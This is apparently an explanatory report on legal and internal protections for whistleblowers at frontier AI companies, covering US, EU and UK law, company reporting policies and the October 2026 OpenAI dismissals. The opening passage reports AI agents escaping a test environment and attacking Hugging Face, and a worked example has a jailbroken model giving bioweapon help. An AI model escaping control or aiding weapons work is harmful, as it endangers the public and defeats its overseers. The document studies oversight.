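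Suppose an OpenAI employee had noticed, before the attack on Hugging Face, that the test environment might not be secure. Agents that escape control and attack another company fit the definition closely. The threshold would have been harder to meet, because the employee would have needed reasonable cause to think that an escape could cause $1 billion of damage or hurt more than 50 people.

A covered employee may take a warning to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The state's Office of Emergency Services is not included, even though companies send their incident reports there. LawAI says an employee can still report a suspected *violation* to that office under section 1102.5, because it is a government agency. LawAI also doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. An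 employee who assumes that any public official qualifies could lose protection.

For most staff, the more useful effect of SB 53 is that it places new legal duties on large developers. A large developer now breaks state law if it makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to follow its own published safety framework, or doesn't report a critical safety incident in time. LawAI concludes that any employee who reasonably suspects one of these violations can report it under section 1102.5, whatever their job. So before presenting a finding as a lawful danger, it is worth checking whether the company has broken a promise in its safety framework.

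SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel, which a covered employee may use in good faith, but its ban on retaliation applies only if the employee has reasonable cause for their belief. LawAI warns that someone could use the channel properly on a sincere hunch, have their identity exposed, and have no claim under section 1107.1.

### Proving that a dismissal was retaliation

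Companies rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider cannot tell who is right, and a court might also find it hard to decide.

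Section 1107.1 makes this easier for employees. The employee has to show that the disclosure was probably a contributing factor, but not that it was the main one. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A company could still win if it had a detailed record of the employee's poor performance from before the report, but it would have a harder time if it began keeping that record the week after.

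The employee can also ask a court for a temporary order, such as one suspending the dismissal, and must show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge has to consider whether the company's action would frighten other staff, and an appeal doesn't put the order on hold. Such an order may matter more than compensation to someone who wants to keep working on the model they are worried about.

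Lawyers disagree about what else an employee who wins can get. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) warns employers of civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, as well as damages. LawAI says that the million-dollar penalties are for other breaches of SB 53 and that retaliation carries only the older $10,000 penalty. Section 1107.1 supports LawAI, because it mentions legal fees and court orders but no civil penalty. It doesn't mention damages either, but LawAI and Greenberg Traurig both think that employees can claim them. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* expects lawsuits over what relief is available.

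### When the danger is also a securities matter

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting fraud brought down the energy company Enron. The act forbids public companies from retaliating against an employee who reports suspected fraud on shareholders, a breach of SEC rules, or certain other frauds under federal law. The employee may report to a federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. An employee who faces retaliation must file a complaint with the Department of Labor within 180 days of it.

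The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies, and an employee who wins a retaliation claim receives double back pay. But the employee must have told the SEC before the company retaliated. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a property company's vice-president who had reported suspected securities violations only to senior management.

Because of this difference, an AI company's staff gain rights when it sells shares to the public. If a researcher at a private company tells only her manager that the company has lied to investors about its safety tests, Sarbanes-Oxley does not apply to her employer, and Dodd-Frank does not protect her because she has not told the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley would protect her for saying the same thing once the company's share registration takes effect, but not when it has only announced plans to sell shares. Staff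 at Google and Meta in the United States already have this protection, because Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are public companies.

A company that sells shares to the public also has to describe serious risks to its business in a prospectus and annual reports, and an employee may know that a description is false. If the prospectus says that the company tests every model for help with biological weapons, but it skipped one, that may be a securities violation. A frightening test result is probably not a violation if the company hasn't misled investors about it.

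Contractors' staff have some protection too. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley covers employees of private firms that work for public companies. The act may therefore bar a private testing firm hired by Google from dismissing an employee for reporting a fraud on Alphabet's shareholders.

None of this covers leaks to the press. Boeing dismissed two auditors who had talked to a Seattle newspaper about the company's internal controls, and a federal appeals court ruled in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011) that Sarbanes-Oxley didn't protect them.

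### New York and the RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act sets safety and reporting duties for frontier AI companies, much as SB 53 does, but the legislature left out an anti-retaliation rule. Staff in New York rely instead on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers every industry and is in several ways better than what California offers.

Section 740 protects current and former employees, as well as independent contractors who are not employers. They may report a suspected breach of law or a practice they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that serious harm to a single person can qualify. They can report to a supervisor or a public body, including a legislator. Before going to a public body, the employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, with exceptions such as an imminent and serious danger.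 An employee who wins can get their job back, with lost pay and sometimes punitive damages.

The RAISE Act still helps indirectly. Once one of its duties is in force, someone who reports a breach is reporting a violation of law and does not have to persuade a judge that the danger was substantial.

### The European Union

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers far more people than American laws. Member states must protect employees, contractors, volunteers, trainees, shareholders and job applicants who report a breach they learned of through work, along with colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation. The directive has expressly applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

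The directive protects reports of breaches, including likely future ones and conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. A report of a danger is protected only if the danger involves such a breach. But the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A company that releases such a model after a disturbing test result, and does little to address that result, may therefore be breaking EU law, though the same conduct might be legal in Texas.

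The person needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. They can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has run an online reporting tool since November 2025. It accepts reports in any EU language and lets people exchange messages with officials anonymously through a secure inbox.

The law usually protects someone who goes public only if they have already reported the breach and seen no proper action within the time allowed, typically three months. They can go public without reporting first if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent danger to the public, or that an authority would fail to protect them from retaliation or to deal with the breach. If the employer then punishes them, it has to prove that it had another reason.

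People outside Europe can use the tool, but it mainly offers them anonymity. The directive works through member states' employment laws, so an engineer whose job and contract are in California would have trouble using German law to get the job back.

### Britain

The Employment Rights Act 1996 voids some gagging terms and protects workers from retaliation. Workers here include many agency staff as well as employees. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show something on the act's list, which includes dangers to health or safety even if they are lawful. Unlike SB 53, the act sets no minimum number of victims.

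The conditions become stricter the further a disclosure goes beyond the employer. A worker who tells the employer needs little more than the reasonable beliefs above. To tell a regulator on the government's official list, they must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the subject falls within that regulator's remit. The remit condition is awkward for frontier AI, which does not fit neatly into any of the existing areas of regulation that the list follows, such as data protection or workplace safety. Members of Parliament are also on the list.

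A worker who tells anyone else, including a journalist or an outside evaluator, is protected only if they reasonably believe the information is substantially true, are not acting for personal gain, and are acting reasonably in all the circumstances. Usually they must also have already raised the matter with the employer or a listed regulator, or have good reason to fear punishment or a cover-up if they did. A looser test applies to exceptionally serious failures, and a judge may well count a model that could help someone make a biological weapon as one.

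The act also treats a report to someone outside the company as a report to the employer if it follows a procedure the employer has authorised. Google could therefore name an evaluator in its whistleblowing policy, which would give its London researchers strong protection when they talk to that evaluator.

An employee dismissed for whistleblowing can claim compensation even if they were dismissed on their first day of work, and the amount has no upper limit. They can also ask a tribunal to keep their pay going until the case is decided, but must apply within seven days of losing the job.

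### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would be the first federal anti-retaliation law written for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. Its original text already includes contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues say a later version added them.

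The bill protects reports about an "AI security vulnerability", which is a lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, and about an "AI violation". An AI violation is any breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Because the second part of that definition depends on the company's response as well as the danger, a researcher who reports a result an hour after finding it may have trouble pointing to a failure, though a reasonable belief that there is one would be enough. The bill's requirement of a reasonable belief is stricter than the good faith requirement described in Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

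The permitted recipients are regulators, law enforcement agencies, the attorney general, members and committees of Congress, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem.

Someone who wins would get their job back and receive twice their lost pay, plus interest, compensation and legal costs. A researcher who earned $400,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months would have lost $600,000, so they would receive $1.2 million in back pay before interest. If the company also cancelled $2 million of their vested equity, a court could award that sum as compensation or dismiss it as too speculative. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to settle this with one sentence that names cancelling equity as retaliation.

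Before suing, the researcher must complain to the Department of Labor and wait 180 days for a decision. That complaint follows the procedure in an aviation law, which has a 90-day filing deadline. The longer time limits, up to six years after the retaliation and in some cases ten, apply only to the lawsuit, so someone who relied on them could lose the claim after three months.

No contract could waive these rights, and an arbitration clause could not keep the claim out of court. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, consider this important because even an unenforceable agreement can deter people from speaking. Sayidali and colleagues reply that these provisions do little for a researcher who is still deciding whether to speak. They prefer the SEC's Rule 21F-17, under which the agency can fine a company for the agreement alone. One such fine in the 2024 financial year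 was $18 million.

More than 20 public-interest groups endorsed the bill within a month, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*. But it was still in committee in June 2026, when Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. At the end of September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks on a broader AI safety bill were also going badly. In a coalition letter that month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told senators that whistleblower protections deserved attention but did not include them in their minimum demands. Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December, so anyone hoping to rely on the amendment should check whether it is in the final text.

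A rival bill, the Great American AI Act, would protect fewer disclosures than S. 1792. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft for comment in June 2026, before introducing it. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes remedies like those in S. 1792, but only for reporting a violation of federal AI law. For three years, the draft would also override state laws aimed specifically at developing AI models. This would probably remove SB 53's protection for warnings about lawful dangers, and the summary mentions nothing to replace it, though section 1102.5 would survive because it applies to every industry. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thinks that, as written, overriding state law would make it do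 more harm than good.

The FRONTIER Act, another bill, has no whistleblower protection. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes this as odd because the bill would set up a confidential government channel through which any member of the public could report AI incidents. A company could dismiss an employee for using the channel unless another law protected them.

### One test result, four recipients

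LawAI's article on designing whistleblower laws imagines a safety test in which a model, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets around its safeguards), gives extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway. The table assumes that the release breaks no American or British law and that the employee who ran the test wants to warn someone. It also assumes that she has good evidence and works where each law in the table applies.

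| Law | Her manager | A regulator | An outside evaluator | A journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | No, because she suspects no violation | No | No | No |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, if she is a covered employee | Yes, if she is covered and tells the attorney general or a federal authority | No | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No, unless the company misled investors | No, with the same exception | No | No |
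| Dodd-Frank | No | No, unless she tells the SEC about a securities violation | No | No |
| New York, section 740 | Yes | Yes, normally after trying the employer | No | No |
| EU directive | Yes, if she suspects a breach of the AI Act | Yes, on the same condition | No, unless the company uses it as a reporting channel | Only for a suspected breach, and usually after reporting it |
| Britain | Yes | Yes, if the regulator is on the list for that subject | Possibly, under the stricter test, or yes if company policy allows it | Possibly, under the stricter test |
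| S. 1792 (a bill) | Yes, if the company failed to respond properly | Yes, on the same condition | No | No |

Small changes to the facts would change the answers. If the company had told the public that the test found nothing, it may have broken SB 53, and section 1102.5 would then protect her if she told her manager or an agency. If she were a self-employed tester, she would lose both Californian protections but keep New York's. If the model instead helped with hacking likely to cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, as in an example from Bullock and Arnold, SB 53 would no longer cover her warning because the damage would be far below the law's $1 billion threshold.

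### How far protection should reach

The column for outside evaluators became relevant in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. In the statement Nolan quotes, Charlie Bullock withheld judgment on the dismissals, but he knew of no law that protects such disclosures and doubted that one should.

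The main reason, according to his article with Arnold, is that if the law protected disclosures to anyone, a disgruntled employee could pass technical secrets to a competitor and claim to be a whistleblower. LawAI adds that a rival could hire people just to learn what they know. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections on similar grounds, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

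These are good arguments against a right to tell anyone anything, but they are weaker against a right to tell an evaluator that has promised confidentiality and already handles the companies' secrets. Deciding which organisations qualify would be hard, since anyone can register a non-profit and call it a safety group. The draft Great American AI Act would have the government license independent organisations to audit AI companies. Although the licences are not intended for whistleblowing, Congress could also permit whistleblowers to report to those organisations.

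LawAI's own analysis of SB 53 also weakens the case for relying on officials alone. It finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act if the company has broken no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. A researcher could follow every rule and keep her job, yet the official who read her warning might be unable to act on it. The analysis also lists as a limitation that SB 53 does not protect employees who go public, even when danger is imminent.

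In the 2024 "right to warn" letter, employees asked companies not to retaliate against people who share confidential information about risks after other ways of reporting have failed, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for 'right to warn'*. This is narrower than a general right to leak, and it is not radical, since British and EU law already work roughly this way. Requiring people to try other routes first also answers much of the worry about leaks to competitors, who are not a plausible last resort for a safety concern.

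Sayidali and colleagues also want wider cover, but mostly for more people rather than more recipients. Their co-author Karl Koch runs AIWI, so they write as advocates. They point out that S. 1792 protects only people whom a company pays, although unpaid academics and volunteer red-teamers also find serious problems. A company can't dismiss these people, but it can cut off their access to the model or sue them, and ordinary anti-retaliation laws barely address either. They accept that breaking the terms of service can be a fair reason to remove someone's access, so a court would have to decide whether the company was enforcing its rules or punishing an inconvenient finding. Courts face the same problem in disputed dismissals, but usually with more evidence.

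A right to go outside official channels as a last resort seems better than protecting only disclosures to officials or protecting every leak. But it is harder to rely on than a simple list of permitted recipients. A researcher in London who goes to the press must judge whether she waited long enough and whether her fears of a cover-up were reasonable, and a tribunal will rule on this only after she has lost her job.

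## Raising a concern inside the company

Most people who find something wrong at an AI company tell a manager or colleague first. What happens next depends largely on the company's whistleblowing policy, which sets out who may report a concern, who looks into it and how soon they must reply. Most frontier AI companies keep these policies private, so outsiders can't tell whether the procedures are good.

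### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
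3. It will support open criticism, and let current and former staff take concerns to the public as well as to those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left the company and signed by name. The other six OpenAI signatories stayed anonymous, and four of them still worked there. The remaining two signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, the only current employee to sign by name. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

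The second principle applies most directly to internal reporting, and the word "verifiably" makes it demanding. A company can promise that it doesn't log who fills in a form, but an employee usually has no way to check. Under this principle, concerns would also go to several recipients, so no single manager could suppress them.

### SB 53's anonymous channel

Part of the second principle is now law in California. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million a year must give its covered employees (the safety staff described in the previous section) a reasonable way to anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53.

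The company must update the person who raised the concern every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses one of them, the company need not share it with that person, though the law doesn't clearly forbid sharing it. The company must also tell covered employees about their rights, either through a notice permanently displayed at work or through a written notice each year.

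SB 53 gives a company 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, but an employee's warning that arrives just after a quarterly briefing could take nearly three months to reach the directors. The law also sets no deadline for finishing an investigation and doesn't require companies to offer an appeal. Failing to provide an internal reporting channel isn't among the breaches that carry fines of up to $1 million.

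### Going through a report

Suppose a tester at OpenAI discovers that the company released a model without running a biological-weapons test that its safety framework requires. She could ask her manager about it, since there may be an innocent explanation. To raise it more formally, she could use the policy that OpenAI (2026) adopted in January, which lets her go to Compliance, the department that checks whether the company follows the law and its own rules. She could also use the Integrity Line, an anonymous channel that Compliance runs. A sound policy offers at least one route that avoids the reporter's own managers.

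How the tester describes the problem also matters, because OpenAI formally investigates "misconduct" but not "AI safety concerns". It lists failing to follow the safety framework as a safety concern, but it counts a breach of law, or an intentional breach of a safety policy, as misconduct. Breaking the framework also breaches SB 53, so she has good grounds to call the missing test misconduct, and it would be sensible to do so in the first line of her report.

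She should then put the concern in writing, even if she has already raised it in a meeting, and state which test was missing, which part of the framework requires it, when she noticed and whom she told. OpenAI's policy lists taking documents outside its IT system as theft, "unless protected by law", so forwarding the test logs to a personal account could give the company a reason to dismiss her. A private note of dates and conversations, without technical details, is safer. A good policy gives her a dated acknowledgement that she can keep. If the policy only encourages people to talk things over, she may have no proof that she raised the matter.

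The content of a report can identify the reporter even when the channel is anonymous. OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify someone on the Integrity Line, and investigators can send questions through it without learning who is answering. But if only three people knew that the test was missing, anyone who reads the report can tell that it probably came from one of them. A reporter can leave out details that only she would know, though this may make the report too vague to investigate. A sound policy specifies who may learn a reporter's name and requires her consent before anyone else does. OpenAI promises to share names only on a "need-to-know basis", but its promise about consent appears only in its appendix for the European Union.

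Policies most often go wrong in the choice of investigator. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out in December 2025 that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against those complaints. The January policy gives Compliance the central role and promises to check for conflicts of interest before assigning a misconduct case. For a safety concern, Compliance consults experts and may decide that the right people are already handling the matter. OpenAI says this is "not considered a formal investigation". It has a reasonable argument for this, because many safety concerns are disagreements about judgment, and knowing how to establish whether someone falsified a record doesn't equip an investigator to settle whether a safeguard is strong enough. But if the head of safety approved the release, someone outside that chain of command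 needs to review it, which the policy doesn't guarantee.

If the tester reports misconduct on Monday 1 February 2027, OpenAI aims to acknowledge it by Wednesday 3 February and, barring special circumstances, to update her by 3 March. It may contact her again 30 to 45 days after the case closes to ask about retaliation, but only for certain kinds of complaint, such as harassment. For a safety concern, it promises only to tell her once the review is over, and it sets no date for that. If she is a covered employee, SB 53 would require OpenAI to give her monthly updates on the concern.

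Useful feedback to the reporter includes what the company found, what it changed and why it rejected any part of her concern. Some of this may have to stay private, particularly if the company disciplines someone. But if the company tells her only that "the review has concluded", she can't judge whether the reviewers understood the problem.

At OpenAI, Compliance can send a safety concern to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The policy doesn't say that the tester who raised the concern can send it to them herself, and it doesn't provide an appeal. A sound appeal process would assign a different person to review the case by a deadline. Without one, her next step may be to go to an outside authority, which the policy says staff can do at any time without telling OpenAI.

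The policy forbids retaliation, then says that this "does not include honest feedback or performance management". No company could promise never to criticise a whistleblower's work, but a hostile manager would probably describe retaliation in those words.

### The published policies

OpenAI opened the Integrity Line in April 2024, according to OpenAI (2026), and published its first whistleblowing policy, of three pages, that October. Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025, covering breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Anthropic column below is based on AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

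| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Breaches of law or company policy, and any good-faith concern that its AI could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy; other policies, unpublished at the time, cover the rest |
| Contractors | Covered, but asked to try their own employer first if the matter is not urgent and involves no OpenAI employee | Written for employees and board members; seems to include research partners and evaluators |
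| Former staff | Covered only where EU law requires it | Not mentioned in AIWI's summary |
| Anonymity | A spoken or written channel that allows replies | A reporting tool from an outside company, NAVEX |
| Independence | Compliance runs the process, but the policy does not say how independent it is of management | The Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports, or the president if they concern that officer |
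| Published statistics | None promised | Promises monitoring and reviews, but not publication of the results |

OpenAI's policy is much broader, but Anthropic's is clearer about who receives a complaint. Complaints go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then co-founder Jared Kaplan, who is also responsible for making sure the company follows the framework. This is a weakness because a report that Anthropic has broken the framework may be, in part, a report that Kaplan has not done his job. Employees should not have to accuse him personally to get someone else to read it.

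AIWI had reviewed OpenAI's earlier policy and sent the company 13 recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version at least partly addressed eight of them. AIWI praised the deadlines and the separate category for safety concerns, and noted that any employee can apparently use the anonymous line, although SB 53 requires this only for covered employees. But the policy doesn't mention SB 53's monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may provide both anyway, but an employee reading the policy would not know to expect them.

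In the same assessment, AIWI wrote that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies. A month earlier, it had also listed the French company Mistral among those that had published nothing or only fragments. Some of these companies do have policies. xAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), answers the non-profit collected for its safety ratings, that it had one but kept it private because it "only applies to xAI employees". This is a poor reason, since every company's policy applies mainly to its own staff, and people considering a job at xAI might want to read it.

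### The campaign for publication

AIWI launched its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories, including academics, lawyers and former AI company staff. The campaign's open call, *AI Companies*, distinguishes three levels of openness. At level 0 a company says only that a policy exists. At level 1 it publishes the policy, and at level 2 it also publishes evidence of how well the system works, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and how many reporters later left the company. AIWI asks companies for at least level 1. It argues that they lose nothing by publishing because whistleblowing policies contain no trade secrets, which seems right.

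Level 2 would be more useful but harder to interpret. A company with 4,000 staff and two reports a year may have few problems, or its staff may not trust the channel. AIWI cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies, which found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines. This suggests that executives need not be embarrassed by a high number, though it doesn't show that reporting prevented the fines, since well-run companies may both welcome complaints and break fewer laws. Publication is also fairly normal elsewhere. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% published whistleblowing statistics.

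Karl Koch of AIWI told the magazine Transformer that one AI company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. He would not name the company because he still hoped to work with it. Meta and Alphabet did not answer the magazine's questions about publishing their policies.

### What staff tell surveys

There is little good evidence on how AI company staff see these channels. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reports on a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm. Of the AI workers surveyed, 82% said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity.

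The headline describes these as safety concerns, but the question also covered concerns about a model's abilities and accuracy. Someone who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales demo would count towards the 82%. "AI workers" is also a much wider group than the staff of frontier companies. The number of respondents and how the agency found them are worth checking before quoting the figure.

AIWI's own interviews with current and former insiders are more directly relevant, though AIWI quotes participants without giving counts. Many did not know or understand their company's system. One found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures, and another expected that using them would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had attended whistleblowing training, which would discourage the people who needed the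 training from attending.

AIWI and Coventry University are also running an anonymous survey for employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI. The core part takes five minutes and asks about awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate reports. Respondents need not name their employer, so AIWI tries to exclude impostors with questions that only insiders could answer. It promises to collect no metadata but says it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to spot false entries. These may be different kinds of data, but a nervous employee would want that explained before taking part. AIWI plans to publish a report on the results.

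### Whether to report internally first

An internal report can work much faster than any other kind. If an employee reports that a test was missed before a release, a manager can delay the release the same afternoon, while a regulator may need weeks to understand what the test was for. Colleagues also have context, and may know that another team ran the test under a different name. Nothing confidential leaves the company, which protects its secrets and spares the employee an argument about whether she was entitled to share them.

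In the case studies that AIWI has collected from AI and the wider tech industry, most whistleblowers raised their concerns internally first and usually went outside the company only after that had failed. A good internal channel therefore also protects the company from leaks.

The argument against raising a concern internally is that the company learns who is unhappy before anyone outside knows there is a problem. The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, advises insiders to avoid internal channels in general, especially where company lawyers handle the reports, because those lawyers must act in the company's interest. Even reporting one's own mistake may not be safe. One of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October says she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*).

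AIWI cites an SEC figure that 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. That share depends partly on how many whistleblowers start internally, and AIWI also says that about 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 did. If 750 of 1,000 whistleblowers start internally and 250 go straight to an authority, and companies punish 95 of the first group and five of the second, the risk is about 12.7% for those who start internally and 2% for the others, roughly six times as high. If 900 start internally instead, the risks are about 10.6% and 5%, only about twice as high. The true ratio is unknown, because the 75% figure covers people who won awards, and they are not typical whistleblowers. Still, it makes sense that reporting internally is riskier, because a company can't punish someone for a confidential tip that it never hears about.

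AIWI suggests asking whether senior management already knows about the problem, which is probably the best single guide. If a junior engineer skipped the biological-weapons test by mistake, the company's leaders would presumably want to know, and an internal report is likely to work. If the chief executive approved skipping it to meet a launch date, management would learn nothing from the report except who objects, so the tester should see an independent lawyer before using the internal channel. If the company also misled investors, she may need to tell the SEC first to gain Dodd-Frank's protection.

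## Speaking outside the company, alone or with colleagues

The tester who finds that OpenAI skipped a biological-weapons test may have tried the internal channel without success, or may have good reason to think it would fail. She can then go to someone outside the company, such as an evaluator, a legislator or a journalist. She can also resign and publicly explain why, or act with colleagues through a joint letter or a union.

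### Choosing a route

| Route | What it can achieve | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluator | A technical judgment from people who may already have access to the company | Dismissal for sharing confidential information, even if talking to evaluators is part of the job |
| Legislator | Public questions to the company, a hearing and perhaps a law | Delay; most legislators can ask for answers but not compel them |
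| Journalist | Publicity within days | Little legal protection; a hunt for the source |
| Public resignation | Attention, and no further fear of dismissal | Loss of salary, unvested equity and access to information |
| Joint letter | Proof that a concern is widely shared | The company can ignore it, and it has a list of names |
| Union | An organisation that lasts, with a right to bargain if it wins recognition | Delay; the subjects that matter most may fall outside that right |

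Outside evaluators, such as researchers at METR or Redwood Research, are usually the best judges of a technical warning because they can tell an alarming test result from a routine one. But they cannot order a company to do anything. A committee of Congress can compel a chief executive to testify, though its members may first need someone to explain the purpose of the test.

Leaking to a journalist usually gets the fastest reaction, but it can hurt people who had nothing to do with the leak. Once a secret is published, the company will look at everyone who knew it, and the staff who work most closely with outsiders are obvious suspects.

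Many people use several routes. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI, spoke to reporters and then signed the "right to warn" letter. The order can matter because British and EU law usually protect a public disclosure only after a report to the employer or an authority.

### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around 1 October 2026. A week later they published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of the company's oversight bodies. In it they describe their work at OpenAI. Korbak studied whether people can monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. He was also METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni also took part in that investigation, and was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable.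 Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

The dismissals came at an awkward time for OpenAI. On 12 September, Sam Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. At the end of the month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The dismissals followed two days later, according to Koch and his co-authors.

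The first reports about OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers concerned an alleged leak. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal story that the three had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reported that OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and later told her that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quoted OpenAI's 9 October announcement that "a thorough investigation" had found breaches of clear policies.

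OpenAI has not published separate reasons for each person. The table shows what it has said about all three alongside their own accounts, which come from the letter and from posts that Huo and Forlini quote.

| | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's reply | OpenAI's public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | "Talking to METR was my job"; he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation | It has not linked the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident |
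| Balesni | "Speaking too much to third party safety organizations" | He never shared the company's intellectual property, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them | The violations went beyond work with an outside evaluation group |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she clicked by accident and told the executive within minutes | All three broke policies more than once; it has given no public details about the email |

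The accounts conflict most directly over Korbak. If OpenAI's head of safety told him that METR was the reason, the company's public explanation leaves out the main point. But he says he was told this verbally, so he may have no document to prove it.

Balesni's account is also only a partial denial. He says he shared materials after removing sensitive details, but OpenAI may have disagreed with him about which details were sensitive. The three believe they never dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs, which is compatible with an honest misunderstanding about what those mandates allowed.

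Korbak and colleagues also deny leaking to The Information, which had reported on 1 September that OpenAI might be using a new, less monitorable type of model. They point out that the article damaged their attempt to get industry-wide agreement on limits for such models. They had heard rumours about a board-level memo, but say that nobody at OpenAI raised it with them. A fair investigation would normally put an allegation like that to the people it concerned.

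OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which were to honour its promises to outside auditors, keep frontier models monitorable, and support open discussion between its safety researchers and outsiders. The researchers had also asked for clear rules on working with outside safety groups. If OpenAI agrees with that request, its insistence that the existing policies were clear is hard to understand.

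### What emerged after 12 October

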